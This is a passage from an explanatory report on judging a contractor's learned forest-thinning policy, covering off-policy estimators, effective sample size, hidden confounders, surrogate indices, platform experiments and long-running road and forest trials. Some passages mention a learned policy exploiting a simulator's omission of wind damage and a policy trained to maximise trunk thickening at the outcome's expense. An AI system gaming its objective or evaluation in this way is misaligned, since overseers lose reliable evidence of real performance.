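Here d_c(s) is how often stands are in state s under the candidate policy, and d_p(s) is how often they were under the past policy. If dense stands made up 40 per cent of the past forest and would make up 20 per cent under the candidate policy, the first ratio is 0.5. If the forester chose the action that the candidate policy always takes in dense stands only half the time, the second ratio is 2, and the weight is 1. Each decision's weight has only these two factors, however many decisions came before it.

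Nobody has seen the forest the candidate policy would produce, so the analyst has to estimate d_c from the records. The method of Liu and colleagues looks for weights that make the weighted number of stands entering each state equal the weighted number in it. Unlike plain importance sampling, this method requires the Markov assumption. That assumption can fail if, for example, the machines that thinned one stand damaged its roots and nobody recorded it, because two stands that look alike in the records are then in different states. The past policy must also have reached every state that the candidate policy would reach.

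Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2020), in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, prove that the variance of plain importance sampling grows exponentially with the number of decisions under fairly general conditions. With state-visitation weights, the variance can grow as slowly as the square of that number if the ratios stay bounded. But they also construct a two-decision example in which plain importance sampling has the lowest variance, at 0.23, compared with 0.27 for the per-decision version and 0.32 for state-visitation weights, even when the analyst knows those weights exactly. Once each step has its own weight, the errors in the rewards from different steps can reinforce each other. With only five decisions, the agency's analyst can't assume that the more sophisticated method is more accurate.

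Another approach is to fit a value function, a statistical model that predicts total growth from a given state and action onwards. The analyst first fits a model of growth in the last decade. For the fourth decision, the analyst takes the growth that followed and adds the model's prediction for the stand's new state, assuming that the candidate policy makes the next choice. If a thinned stand grew 45 cubic metres and the model predicts 60 for the decade after, the analyst fits the fourth-decision model to a total of 105. The analyst then repeats this step for the third, second and first decisions. Every stand contributes to each round, whatever its foresters did later, so little data is wasted. But any error in one round carries over into the next, and a model of the wrong form gives a biased answer however many records there are.

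Yin, Wang and Wang (2025), in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*, point out that in simple cases, fitting a value function to past records amounts to building a model of the process from those records and running the new policy in it. In those cases the fitted value function is a small simulator, and the director should be as suspicious of it as of any other simulator.

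Doubly robust estimators combine a prediction model with weights. For a single decision, the estimate is the average over all records of

predicted growth under the candidate's choice + w × (actual growth − predicted growth)

Suppose the candidate policy thins every stand and the model predicts growth of 50. Foresters thinned half the stands, and those grew by 45. Each thinned stand has a weight of 2, so the average correction is 0.5 × 2 × (45 − 50) = −5, and the estimate is 50 − 5 = 45, which is correct. The method is called doubly robust because it works if either the weights or the model is right. Over several decisions, however, it again multiplies the weights together.

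Yin and colleagues give these rates for problems with few enough states and actions to count:

| Method | Growth of the squared error with H decisions | What it needs besides overlap and no hidden reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | Exponential | The past policy's probabilities |
| Doubly robust | Exponential | Correct probabilities or a correct prediction model |
| State visitation | H³ | A complete description of the state |
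| Fitted value function | H² | A complete description of the state and a suitable model |

Going from 5 decisions to 50 multiplies H² by 100 and 2ᴴ by about 35 trillion, so an analyst with a long sequence of decisions has little choice but to accept the extra assumptions. None of these methods helps if overlap fails or if foresters made decisions for reasons the data don't record.

### Effective sample size

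When weights are very uneven, a few histories determine the result. The effective sample size shows how many equally weighted histories would carry about as much information:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

For the 94 matching stands with a weight of 32 each, this gives 94. Now suppose that foresters' past choices were less even, so that 90 of the matching stands have a weight of 10 and four have a weight of 500:

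(90 × 10 + 4 × 500)² / (90 × 10² + 4 × 500²) = 2,900² / 1,009,000 = 8.3

A contractor could truthfully report that 94 stands support the estimate even though it depends mostly on four of them, so the director should ask for the effective sample size and the largest weights. The weights should also average about 1 over all 3,000 histories, as they do here. An average far from 1 means the probabilities are wrong or the records contain too few matching histories.

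Li (2026), in *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, tested how well this number predicts errors. The benchmark covers one-off decisions about whom to treat when the budget is enough for only a fixed share of people. Li varied how closely the past policy resembled the candidate policy.

| Past policy | Median effective sample size, as a share of the records | Cases where importance sampling was off by more than 10 per cent |
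|---|---|---|
| Used the candidate's own scores | 56 per cent | 8 per cent |
| Used another learned policy's scores | 42 per cent | 13 per cent |
| Used unrelated scores | 19 per cent | 32 per cent |

No weight in this test could exceed 50, so the failures did not come from a handful of absurd weights.

Effective sample size was much less useful for comparing candidate policies on a single set of records, which is what the agency has to do. A lower effective sample size went with a larger error in only 58 per cent of the sets, hardly better than chance. A low value is therefore a good reason to distrust an estimate, but a slightly higher value does little to justify choosing one candidate over another.

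The agency never recorded how likely a forester was to thin a given stand, so the analyst would have to estimate it. In Li's most worrying result, replacing the past policy's exact probabilities with estimates raised the share of cases in which importance sampling was off by more than 10 per cent from 6 per cent to between 37 and 63 per cent, depending on the estimation method. Doubly robust estimates hardly changed. Li's simulated past policy was unusually hard to reconstruct, so the errors from importance sampling may normally be smaller.

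The crudest method assigned everyone the average probability of treatment. With this method, a low effective sample size, which was meant to warn of large errors, went with smaller ones. The median error was 4 per cent in the quarter of cases with the lowest effective sample size and 35 per cent in the quarter with the highest.

An agency could easily make the mistake of calculating weights from the average thinning rate. Foresters might have thinned in half of past decisions overall, but in 90 per cent of those for dense stands and 10 per cent of those for sparse ones. A sparse stand that was thinned should then have a weight of 10 (1/0.10) under a policy that thins it, but an analyst using the average would give it a weight of 2 (1/0.50).

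### When estimators approve the wrong policy

Overlap fails completely when a policy uses actions that nobody has tried. *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues, 2025) measured the consequences with film recommendations. The past policy could recommend 800 films, and the new policies could recommend those and 200 new ones. The researchers simulated viewers' reactions with a model fitted to real ratings, so they knew the true value of every policy.

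They trained 210 policies with each of two methods, an ordinary one and another that made cautious predictions about unfamiliar choices. They then approved a policy if its estimated value, based on 50,000 recorded recommendations, was higher than the past policy's. The table shows how many unsafe policies, those that were actually no better than the past policy, were approved.

| Estimator | Unsafe policies approved, ordinary training | Unsafe policies approved, cautious training |
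|---|---|---|
| Prediction model alone | 100 per cent | 100 per cent |
| Doubly robust | 72 per cent | 47 per cent |
| Importance sampling | 10 per cent | 32 per cent |

The doubly robust estimator let through almost half of the unsafe policies in the better case and nearly three quarters in the worse one. A new film has no past reactions to correct the prediction model, so the estimator relies on the model's prediction alone. Importance sampling appears safer, but with ordinary training it also rejected 78 per cent of the policies that were real improvements. It has no records of new films either, so it in effect assigns a value of zero to each recommendation of one.

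These were single decisions with immediate reactions and plenty of data. In a forest, a familiar action can be new in its context. Foresters have thinned many stands but hardly any in two successive decades, so the records, too, would be largely unable to test the policy that exploited the simulator's omission of wind damage.

Choosing among several candidate policies is also unreliable. Li compared importance sampling with a prediction model. With three candidates, the two methods picked the best one in 57 to 68 per cent of cases, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. With about seven, they picked it in 31 to 36 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for guessing. Importance sampling also favoured whichever candidate was easiest to evaluate, and in the worst case chose it 2.8 times as often as it was actually the best.

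The optimizer's curse returns if the analyst evaluates the policy on the records the developer used to train it. In Li's tests with known effects, doubly robust estimates of such policies were 6 to 39 per cent too high. Fitting the prediction model on separate records, a common precaution, made the bias worse because the policy had still been fitted to chance variation in the evaluation records. Withholding some records from the policy's training as well did work. The agency's contractor trained the policy in a simulator, but if it calibrated that simulator on the agency's records, those records are no longer independent evidence about the policy.

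### What foresters saw and did not write down

A forester who walks through a stand notices things that never reach a database. Suppose half of the agency's stands have root rot and nobody recorded which. Over a decade, healthy stands grow 55 cubic metres per hectare and diseased ones 45, and thinning makes no difference to either. Foresters could see the disease, so they thinned 80 per cent of the healthy stands and 20 per cent of the diseased ones:

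thinned stands: 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 45 = 53

unthinned stands: 0.2 × 55 + 0.8 × 45 = 47

In the records, thinning appears to add 6 cubic metres per decade, or 0.6 a year. This apparent effect is larger than the candidate policy's entire predicted gain, and none of it is real. The estimate would still pass every check described so far. Foresters thinned half of the stands, so overlap looks perfect, no weight is above 2, and the effective sample size is large. Adding more records would narrow the margin of error without correcting the estimate.

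With bridges, the bias probably tends to be in the opposite direction. Engineers repair the bridges that worry them most, so repaired bridges may fail more often than unrepaired ones with the same official rating. This can make repairs seem useless or even harmful.

Prado, de Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *JUBILEE*, studied this kind of bias in simulated debt collection, where the true answers are known. Each simulated world had a million loans, and collectors put more effort into borrowers whose difficulties didn't appear in the records. The standard estimators undervalued a policy of visiting borrowers at home by about a fifth, and the intervals around the doubly robust estimates mostly missed the true value. Several estimators agreed closely, but only because they were algebraically almost the same in this setting. If a contractor presents three similar estimates from the same records,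 their agreement may therefore add little evidence that they are correct.

The error also changed which policy looked best. When Prado and colleagues defined value as the cash collected, without subtracting the cost of the visits, home visits were the best policy, but the doubly robust estimator missed this in nearly every run where past decisions had hidden reasons. The large error disappeared when they used only decisions the simulation had assigned at random, because random choices have no hidden reasons. Those decisions were a small share of the total, though, so the margins of error were about three times as wide and often left the best policy uncertain.

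Few foresters have decided by lottery, so the agency probably can't use this remedy on its old records. The analyst can at least calculate how strong a hidden reason would have to be to explain the result. With the 80 and 20 per cent above, the false gain is 0.6 times the difference in growth between healthy and diseased stands. A difference of 8.3 cubic metres per decade would produce the whole predicted gain of 0.5 cubic metres a year. Retired foresters may be able to say whether they routinely saw differences that large.

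### Short records, shared disasters and a changing climate

The example with 94 matching stands optimistically assumed fifty years of complete records. If usable records begin in 1995, no stand has a complete history. Each has three decisions, and about 375 stands match the candidate's first three choices. The per-decision method can use these stands to estimate growth over the first three decades, which is a useful check on the contractor's forecasts of 4.5, 5.4 and 5.8. It provides no evidence about the last two decades, when most of the gain is expected. Predicting later growth from early results requires further assumptions about how the two are linked.

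Counting each stand as a separate history is also questionable. Fire and beetles spread, so the growth of one stand depends partly on what foresters did in neighboring stands. If the effects reach across the whole forest, the agency has one history of 15,000 decisions rather than 3,000 histories of five decisions each, and no candidate policy will match every decision in it. An analyst might treat groups of stands separated by rivers or farmland as separate histories, but this leaves far fewer histories to work with. The same difficulty arises with bridges on one road network, where closing one bridge puts more traffic on the others.

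The weights correct for differences between the policies but not for differences between the past and the future. At best, the agency learns how the candidate policy would have performed in the climate of the last fifty years. An analyst could also reweight the decades. If one of the past five was dry and three of the next five will be, the records from the dry decade get a weight of 3 and the rest a weight of 0.5. But then 60 per cent of the forecast depends on a single decade, including any storms and beetle outbreaks that occurred in it. Reweighting can't help if the future climate is hotter than any in the records, because the records don't overlap with it.

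### When to refuse the estimate

Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of statistical guarantees for learned policies, advises developers to check how well the data cover the new policy before doing anything else. If coverage is poor, they should estimate a range instead of relying on a single figure, and hold back the policy until they have more data. For a website that may take a week. The forest agency might wait decades, so it will feel some pressure to accept a weak estimate. It should write its conditions down before it sees the result, and refuse to count an off-policy estimate as evidence for the fifty-year claim in any of these cases:

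- The candidate policy often takes actions, or sequences of actions, that foresters never took in similar stands.
- The effective sample size is too small to show the required gain. With the spread assumed above, it takes about 43 equally weighted histories to show that an estimated gain of 0.5 cubic metres a year is really above 0.2. Ninety-four would be enough and three would not.
- Nobody can reconstruct how likely past foresters were to thin each kind of stand, and the result changes substantially under different plausible reconstructions.
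- Foresters acted on things they didn't record, and a hidden reason of believable strength could account for the whole gain.
- The developer used the same records to train the policy or to calibrate the simulator in which it learned.
- The stands affect one another so strongly that the agency has only a few independent histories.
- The claim depends on a climate, or on years of a stand's life, that the records do not cover.

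The last condition alone rules out an off-policy estimate of the invented agency's full claim, which runs to 2076. If the other conditions hold, the director can still accept an estimate for the first decade or two, when the climate will be closest to the one in the records. The policy may still be good even if the director refuses the estimate.

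## Predicting distant outcomes from early measurements

The agency can't learn from past records how the policy will perform in the 2060s, and it can't wait until then to find out. But it could use the candidate policy in some stands, measure them after ten years and predict how they will change over the next forty. Doctors do something similar when they judge an AIDS drug by the amount of virus in patients' blood, long before anyone knows how many will survive. Statisticians call an early measurement a surrogate when it stands in for a distant outcome.

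A good surrogate can save a lot of time. *Short-Long Policy Evaluation with Novel Actions* (Nam, Chandak and Brunskill, 2024) cites research that used the early discharge behaviour of lithium-ion batteries to predict how long they would last. These predictions cut the time needed to compare charging methods from 500 days to 16.

A director who judged the candidate policy by its first ten years of growth, the obvious surrogate for growth over fifty, would reject it in 2036 even if the whole forecast were exactly right. The contractor expects the policy to be behind at that point.

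### The surrogate index

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a condition for a valid surrogate: for someone who already knows the surrogate, knowing the treatment as well must not help to predict the outcome. Two stands with the same early measurements must have the same prospects, whether or not foresters thinned them. A surrogate can meet this condition if the treatment's whole effect passes through it. But Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020), in *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, point out that a single measurement rarely does. Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang therefore combine several early measurements into one prediction, the surrogate index:

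index(S, X) = E[Y | S, X]

Here S is the early measurements, X is what the agency knew about the stand beforehand, such as its age and species, and Y is its growth over fifty years. E is the average over old stands whose fifty-year growth is on record.

To fit the index, an analyst takes those old stands and trains a model, which can be a simple regression, to predict Y from S and X. The old records don't even have to show which stands foresters thinned. The agency then assigns the candidate policy to some of today's stands by lottery, measures S in all of them after ten years and enters the results into the model:

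effect = average index under the candidate policy − average index under current practice

Suppose the analyst uses one surrogate, how many centimetres the average remaining trunk thickens in ten years. In the old records, fifty-year growth in cubic metres per hectare is about 150 + 20 × (centimetres of thickening). If trunks thicken by 6 centimetres under the candidate policy and 5 under current practice, the index predicts growth of 270 and 250. The gain of 20 over fifty years is 0.4 a year, twice what the agency requires. The director would have this estimate forty years before the outcome.

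An index can also help choose a policy. Yang and colleagues used one at *The Boston Globe* to decide which digital subscribers should get a discount. The surrogates were each subscriber's payments and reading in the six months after the offer. The resulting policy performed about as well as one based on actual long-term revenue, and they could rule out a large loss from using surrogates. They also prove that choosing a policy requires slightly weaker assumptions than estimating its value, since an index may misestimate every gain and still rank the policies correctly.

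### How thinning could break the assumptions

The index predicts correctly under three assumptions set out in *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026): random assignment, full mediation and a stable link between early and late outcomes. A thinning policy could violate any of them.

Random assignment fails if foresters choose where to try the new policy, because they would probably pick stands they expect to respond well. If trunks in those stands would have thickened by an extra half centimetre anyway, half of the predicted gain would not come from the policy. Choosing the stands by lottery prevents this, so random assignment is the easiest assumption to satisfy.

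Full mediation means that thinning affects fifty-year growth only through the surrogates. But thinning also lets in the wind, and the machines can damage roots. Suppose storms destroy an extra 15 cubic metres per hectare in the thinned stands over fifty years. The thickness of the surviving trunks in 2036 does not reflect these losses, so the index still predicts a gain of 20 when the real gain is 5, or 0.1 a year, which is too little to justify the change.

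The link between early and late growth may also change. In the old climate, an extra centimetre of trunk went with 20 more cubic metres of wood. If later droughts reduce that to 8, the gain falls to 0.16 cubic metres a year. A policy can also break the link if its developer trains it to maximise the surrogate. Trunks thicken fastest when they have little competition, so the policy would learn to leave very few trees, and the stand would produce much less wood even though each remaining tree grew thick.

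Soil causes a subtler problem. Good soil makes trunks thicken quickly and also keeps the stand growing well for decades, so part of the 20 cubic metres per centimetre reflects soil, which thinning doesn't improve. Prentice's condition then fails even if thinning affects later growth only by thickening the trunks. If the trunks in a thinned stand and a crowded stand thickened equally, the crowded stand probably has better soil, because its trees grew as much despite the competition, and it will probably grow more in future. Knowing which stand the foresters thinned therefore helps to predict the outcome.

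A treatment can improve the surrogate but make the outcome worse, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. In *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices*, Bibaut, Kallus and Lal (2024) describe how this could happen at a streaming service. A change might lead loyal subscribers to watch much more and those close to cancelling to watch slightly less. Average viewing would rise even though more subscribers would cancel.

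### Corrections for noise and hidden causes

Errors in the early measurements usually make the predicted effect too small. Lal, Imbens and Hull (2026), in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies*, show how taking more measurements helps. In their simplest case, with k measurements of the same underlying quantity, the index recovers this share of the true effect:

k × v / (k × v + e)

where v is the variance of the true quantity and e the variance of each measurement's error. If the two variances are equal, one measurement recovers half of the effect, four recover 80 per cent and nine recover 90 per cent. This assumes that the errors are independent. Nine readings from the same three trees wouldn't help much if those trees were untypical of the stand.

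Lal and colleagues tested the approach on nine years of data from a Californian programme that helped welfare recipients find work. Their predictions improved when they used more years and more kinds of measurement, and combined the measurements with ridge regression, which shrinks the weight on each one to reduce the effect of noise. But extra measurements can't correct for a hidden cause such as soil.

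Hung and Chen proposed a method for handling hidden causes and tested it on data from Job Corps, an American training programme for disadvantaged young people. A randomised experiment had already measured the programme's effect on weekly earnings in the fourth year. Hung and Chen split the experiment's participants into two groups, hid the fourth-year earnings in one and the treatment in the other, and tried to recover the effect from earnings and employment in the second and third years.

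| Method | Effect on weekly earnings | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Direct measurement in the experiment | $15.30 | $4.50 to $26.10 |
| Surrogate index | $7.05 | −$0.20 to $14.30 |
| Method that corrects for hidden causes | $16.43 | $0.90 to $32.00 |

The surrogate index found less than half of the effect. Trainees give up some early earnings to be in training, much as a thinned stand of trees gives up some early growth. In ordinary records, though, low early earnings are often a sign of lower ability and predict low earnings later. The index therefore counts the trainees' lost early earnings as a predictor of low later earnings. Its interval is also the narrowest of the three, because it allows for chance but not for wrong assumptions.

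The new method needs two extra measurements that are related to the hidden cause. The treatment and the surrogate must not affect the first, and the second must not directly affect the outcome. Hung and Chen used a high-school equivalency certificate and whether a person's mother tongue was English, though mother tongue could plausibly affect earnings directly. A forest agency might use the height of the previous generation of trees and the plants that grew under the stand before thinning, both of which depend on the soil.

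The correction produces an interval about twice as wide as the index's. Its close match with the experiment is partly luck, because both figures are so uncertain. The method also still assumes full mediation, so it would miss the extra storm damage just as the ordinary index does.

Bibaut and colleagues instead use past randomised experiments, comparing how much each one changed the surrogate with how much it changed the final outcome. Because the experiments assigned treatments at random, hidden causes are balanced between the groups and can't create a false link. With some extra structure, the method can also allow for effects that bypass the main surrogates. It needs many completed experiments, so it suits Netflix, where the three researchers worked.

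### When the policy keeps acting

The standard surrogate index was designed for treatments that end before the surrogate is measured. The candidate policy will still make four decisions in each stand after 2036. Suppose two stands look identical that year, but the candidate policy will soon thin one again while current practice leaves the other alone. Their outcomes will differ even though their surrogates are the same, so Prentice's condition fails.

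Nam, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Long Term Sequential Policy Value Using Softer Surrogates*, replace it with a weaker condition. For the agency, it would be

E[later growth | first decade, candidate policy] = E[later growth | first decade, past policy]

The standard condition would require this to hold for every possible policy, while the weaker one requires it only on average for the two policies the analyst is comparing.

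Nam and colleagues give the example of pupils who use tutoring software. Those who log in regularly from the start tend to do well in the final exam. Under a new policy, human tutors make sure everyone logs in during the first week and then keep visiting twice a week. If these pupils progress like those who logged in regularly without help, the old records predict their exam results correctly. If the tutors stopped visiting after the first week, the early data would look the same but the prediction could be badly wrong.

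To estimate the new policy's value, the analyst trains a model on complete past histories to predict the total outcome from the early part of each history, then applies the model to early data from the new policy. The new policy may include actions that nobody took in the past, as long as they lead to early conditions found in the records. Ordinary off-policy evaluation would fail for such actions because it requires overlap between the actions in the records and those the new policy takes.

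When the softer condition is false, the estimate still measures the value of following the candidate policy for ten years and then going back to current practice. This could be too low if most of the benefit comes from the later thinnings, or much too high if the candidate policy thins in two successive decades and causes wind damage that hardly appears in the old records.

### The HIV and sepsis simulations

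Nam and colleagues tested four versions of their method in two medical simulators, where they could calculate the true value of each policy. In the HIV simulator, the new policy dropped small drug doses. In the sepsis simulator, it could use an extra type of drug. They observed 500 simulated patients under each new policy for the first 10 per cent of the horizon. They also had complete histories from the past policies, 5,000 for sepsis and 2,500 for HIV. For HIV, the same 500 patients each went through the simulation five times.

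| | HIV, 20 of 200 steps | Sepsis, 2 of 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| True value of the past policy | 337.0 | −0.178 |
| True value of the new policy | 404.9 | −0.006 |
| Error from assuming no improvement | 67.9 | 0.172 |
| Errors of the four soft-surrogate methods | 50.6 to 67.2 | 0.03 to 0.04 |
| Error from extending the latest reward | 400.6 | 0.07 |

In the sepsis results, two steps were enough to detect most of the improvement, and the errors were only slightly larger than the 0.02 from following the same number of patients to the end.

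On the HIV estimates, the worst of the four methods did barely better than assuming the new policy changed nothing, and the best probably found about a quarter of the improvement, though Nam and colleagues describe these estimates as accurate too. After 50 steps, when most simulated patients had become stable, extending the latest reward gave an error of 31.8, while all four methods still had errors above 50.

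The appendix repeats the test with eight new policies in each simulator. It lists the size of each error but not the direction, so it doesn't show whether any sepsis policy with a true value below zero received an estimate above zero. For HIV, the directions are fairly easy to infer. The true values range from 342 to 420, but the version that gives more weight to similar past patients seems to have given all eight policies nearly the same estimate. If it underestimated the six best policies and overestimated the worst, all its estimates lie between 349 and 352. An agency choosing among the eight would have learned that they were probably better than the past policy, but not which one to choose.

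All of these policies really were better than the past one, so the tests don't show that the method would catch a harmful policy. The paper also contradicts itself about how soon it could detect the HIV improvement. The main text says that the unweighted version found a highly significant difference after 10 steps, but the appendix gives it a p-value above 0.5, which is no evidence of a difference.

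### Evidence from online platforms

Online companies have far more experience with surrogates than foresters do. A platform with over ten million monthly users typically runs at least 10,000 randomised experiments a year. Most last a few weeks, although the company cares about results over months or years. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, checked how well short-term data can stand in for longer-term results at Netflix. The 200 tests compared 1,098 versions of its recommendation algorithms with the existing ones. An index based on the first 14 days led to the same statistical conclusion as direct measurement over 63 days in about 95 per cent of cases.

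That figure is less impressive than it sounds. Always predicting "no effect" would have been right about 79 per cent of the time, because that share of the 63-day results showed no significant effect. The 63-day average also includes the 14 days used to calculate the index. The index would have approved 65 per cent of the versions that deserved approval after 63 days, and 79 per cent of the versions it approved would have deserved it. None of the versions it approved turned out to be significantly harmful.

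Netflix can accept missing a third of its improvements because shorter tests let it run up to four times as many tests. Zhang and colleagues calculate that 53 per cent more tests would make up for the loss. The forest agency has one candidate policy and can't make up for wrongly rejecting it by testing three more before 2040.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest account of such experience, reporting on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities. The experts largely agreed that effects rarely change sign between the short and long run. They also found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, the short-run version of the outcome itself, and preferred surrogates that managers can understand. Their firmest conclusion was that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment.

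The evidence that reversals are rare comes from a biased sample. Companies usually stop an experiment early if the results are clearly bad, so they seldom learn what would have happened later. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge this and say that systematic evidence is scarce. Even when an effect keeps its sign, its size can change a lot. On the music service Pandora, the effects of changing the number of advertisements could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months.

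The known reversals matter more for thinning than the general rule does. Facebook kept a random group of users on a version of its feed with fewer quality signals, which lower the ranking of material such as clickbait. After one month, these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy, watch time was down by 0.5 per cent after three weeks but higher than in the comparison group after three months. When Facebook sent users only relevant notifications, they spent less time on the site at first but more after a year.

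In each case, the choice that looked better in the early measurement did worse later. Thinning resembles the changes at YouTube and the reduced notifications because it gives up something now for a larger return later. A forest agency should therefore expect such reversals more often than a platform should, and be especially wary of measuring its outcome over a short period.

These companies also use "long-run" for much shorter periods. The workshop's standard example is predicting activity after six months from seven days of data, a ratio of about 26 to 1. The agency's ratio is only 5 to 1, but that doesn't necessarily make its prediction easier. A website's users and competitors will be much the same after six months, while the forest of 2076 will be growing in a different climate. A platform can also compare its surrogate with the real outcome several times a year and replace it when the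 two diverge, whereas the agency has to wait fifty years to make that comparison once.

### Choosing and testing a surrogate for a forest or a bridge

Without repeated checks, an agency has to test a surrogate more thoroughly before relying on it. The following procedure adapts the platforms' methods for a forest and for a bridge authority deciding whether to seal concrete decks against road salt.

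1. **List every way in which the action could affect the distant outcome.** Thinning gives the remaining trees more light, but it also exposes them to wind and can damage their roots. Sealing a deck keeps salt away from the steel bars inside it, which delays rust. Floods may wash away the bridge's foundations, but sealing doesn't affect that risk, so the surrogate can ignore it.

2. **Find an early measurement for each of these effects.** The bridge authority could drill small samples after five years and measure how much salt has reached the depth of the steel. The forest agency could combine trunk thickening with root damage and the share of trees that the wind has blown down. Severe storms are too rare for ten years of data to show the full risk, so the analyst should estimate that part in a simulator and subtract it from the predicted gain.

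3. **Check whether a policy could improve the measurement without improving the outcome.** Sigerson and colleagues mention a platform that might send notifications every seven days because it judges success by activity on day seven. Trunk thickening has a similar weakness, so the agency should also measure the growth of the whole stand. The contractor shouldn't train the policy on the same index that the agency will use to judge it.

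4. **Fit the index on completed trials if there are any, and keep it simple.** Old thinning trials, in which researchers chose the treatments by lottery, are better than ordinary records because soil can't bias the comparison. Estimating an index from experiments alone takes at least as many long experiments as the index has components, according to Sigerson and colleagues. An agency with four trials can't support an index with ten measurements. It should also keep at least one trial out of the fitting, since even a single long experiment can reveal a bad surrogate.

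5. **Test Prentice's condition on the trials that the analyst held back.** The analyst predicts the final outcome from the surrogates and the treatment together. If the treatment still makes a difference, the surrogates have missed part of its effect. Hung and Chen ran this test on Job Corps and found a missing effect of $8.60 a week. After their correction it was close to zero and no longer significant, but with a standard error of $9.47, it could still have been $15 in either direction. An equivalence test is safer. The index predicts a gain of 0.4 and the agency requires 0.2, so the data should show that the surrogates overstate the gain by less than 0.2.

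6. **Compare the decisions as well as the predictions.** For each trial that the analyst held back, the agency should ask which treatment the index would have chosen after ten years and which one was better in the end. It should count wrong approvals and missed improvements separately, because a wrongly approved thinning can't be undone. It should also try the simplest surrogate on the same trials and drop the elaborate index if it does no better.

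7. **Write down which decisions the surrogate may support.** A good result in 2036 could justify extending the policy to more stands, but the agency shouldn't record it as proof of the fifty-year claim. Strictly, it supports one decade of the candidate policy followed by a return to current practice. The record should also name the species, soils and range of weather in the trials, and the year in which staff must measure the same plots again and refit the index.

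## Learning from long-running and accelerated field trials

A surrogate index must be built from finished trials, and if the invented agency starts a fifty-year thinning trial in 2027, it won't finish until 2077. The agency can get physical evidence sooner in three ways. It can use a trial that someone else began decades ago, which assumes the old treatments, sites and weather resemble those the policy will meet. It can speed up whatever causes the damage, which assumes fast damage works the same way as slow damage. Or it can measure sites of different ages today and treat them as one site growing older, which assumes they differ only in age.

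### Forty years of roads from one test

In the late 1950s, the American Association of State Highway Officials (AASHO) built test pavements at a single site in Illinois and had loaded trucks drive over them for about two years. This became known as the AASHO Road Test. Engineers drew from it a rule of thumb that the damage from an axle rises with roughly the fourth power of its load:

equivalent passes = passes × (axle load / standard load)⁴

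Suppose engineers accelerate a road test by using 12-tonne axles, although the road will mostly carry 8-tonne ones. Under the fourth-power rule, each test pass counts as 1.5⁴, or about 5, ordinary passes, so two years of testing represent about ten years of traffic. But if the right exponent for this kind of road is 3, the test represents less than seven years, and if it is 5, about fifteen. Heavier trucks also speed up only the damage that trucks do. Roads are also damaged as asphalt hardens with age and water freezes in the ground below, and a two-year test includes only two years of ageing and two winters.

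The pavement design guides that American highway agencies used from the 1960s to the 2000s relied largely on models from this one test, according to *The Long-Term Pavement Performance Program* (Federal Highway Administration, 2015). But the test included only one type of subgrade, the soil under the road, and no rehabilitated pavements, according to *Reaping the Benefits of the LTPP Investment* (Federal Highway Administration, 2001). By the mid-1980s, trucks were also putting far heavier loads on the roads than they had in the 1950s.

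In some places the models still worked reasonably well, helped by engineers' judgement and local correction factors. In others, roads performed very differently from the predictions, and agencies either paid for more pavement than they needed or built roads that were too weak. These errors came from applying the test's results to other soils and heavier traffic, though the test may have described its own pavements accurately. Traffic grew gradually, so the guides did not become wrong in any particular year.

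### Following 2,500 sections of road

Congress authorised the Long-Term Pavement Performance programme in 1987 to collect evidence from roads in ordinary use. It began with $50 million for five years, when the country was spending $50 billion a year on highways. Since 1989 it has monitored more than 2,500 sections across North America, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Long-Term Pavement Performance Program Updates on Accomplishments and Benefits*, published in January 2026.

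Some sections belonged to existing highways, and agencies built others to the programme's specifications. The purpose-built sections are better evidence about design, for the same reason that thinning trials are better evidence than foresters' records. Engineers lay thick pavement where they expect heavy trucks, so on existing highways thick pavement may appear to wear out as fast as thin pavement.

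A pilot study in eight states, begun in 1982, had already found that the states had plenty of records but had measured and recorded their pavements so differently that combining the results was difficult or impossible. The programme's planners spent several years writing a common guide to data collection. They also compared seven devices for measuring how far a road bends under a load, and the programme later helped set up four centres to calibrate one such device. Planners of a similar programme for bridges adopted its lessons about standardising measurements and documenting how analysts clean the data.

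The programme paid off long before its roads wore out. By 2001 it had produced better equations for predicting pavement temperature, which help engineers choose the right asphalt binder for the local climate. The Federal Highway Administration estimated that this saved $50 million a year, equal to the programme's entire budget for its first five years. The agency put total savings at about $2.5 billion up to 2015, and now puts them at around $6.8 billion up to 2025. These are the agency's own estimates, and they depend on what it thinks roads would have cost without the programme.

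Even so, Congress cut the budget by about a third in 1998, nine years into monitoring that was meant to last twenty. Participants in a 1984 workshop had warned that the programme would need "a long-term commitment of money and dedicated permanent staffing".

Long trials also lose sites. The figure of 2,500 counts every section the programme has ever monitored, and highway agencies resurface roads when drivers need it, even if a trial is still running. This can bias the results. Suppose that after fifteen years, cracks cover 5 per cent of the surface on 60 of 100 test sections and 30 per cent on the other 40. The average is 15 per cent. If the agency resurfaces the worst 40 and the researchers drop them, the average falls to 5 per cent, and the design seems to have improved with age. Researchers should therefore record when and why each section left the trial, and keep failed sections in the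 results as failures. Leaving out plots flattened by a storm would be the same mistake in a forest trial.

### Plots in Brandenburg measured since 1878

Foresters in the German state of Brandenburg set up their first long-term experiments in 1870 to find the best spacing, thinning and felling age for each species. In *Long-Term Growth Trends of 18 Native and Non-Native Tree Species*, Engel, Hagemann and Schröder (2025) analysed measurements from 1,765 of the plots, which date back to 1878 and were usually taken every five years.

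Trees grow more slowly in height as they get old, so a simple plot of growth against time would mix ageing with changes in the environment. Engel and colleagues separated the two with a model of this form, fitted to the tallest trees of each species:

yearly height growth = effect of age on that plot + effect of the calendar year

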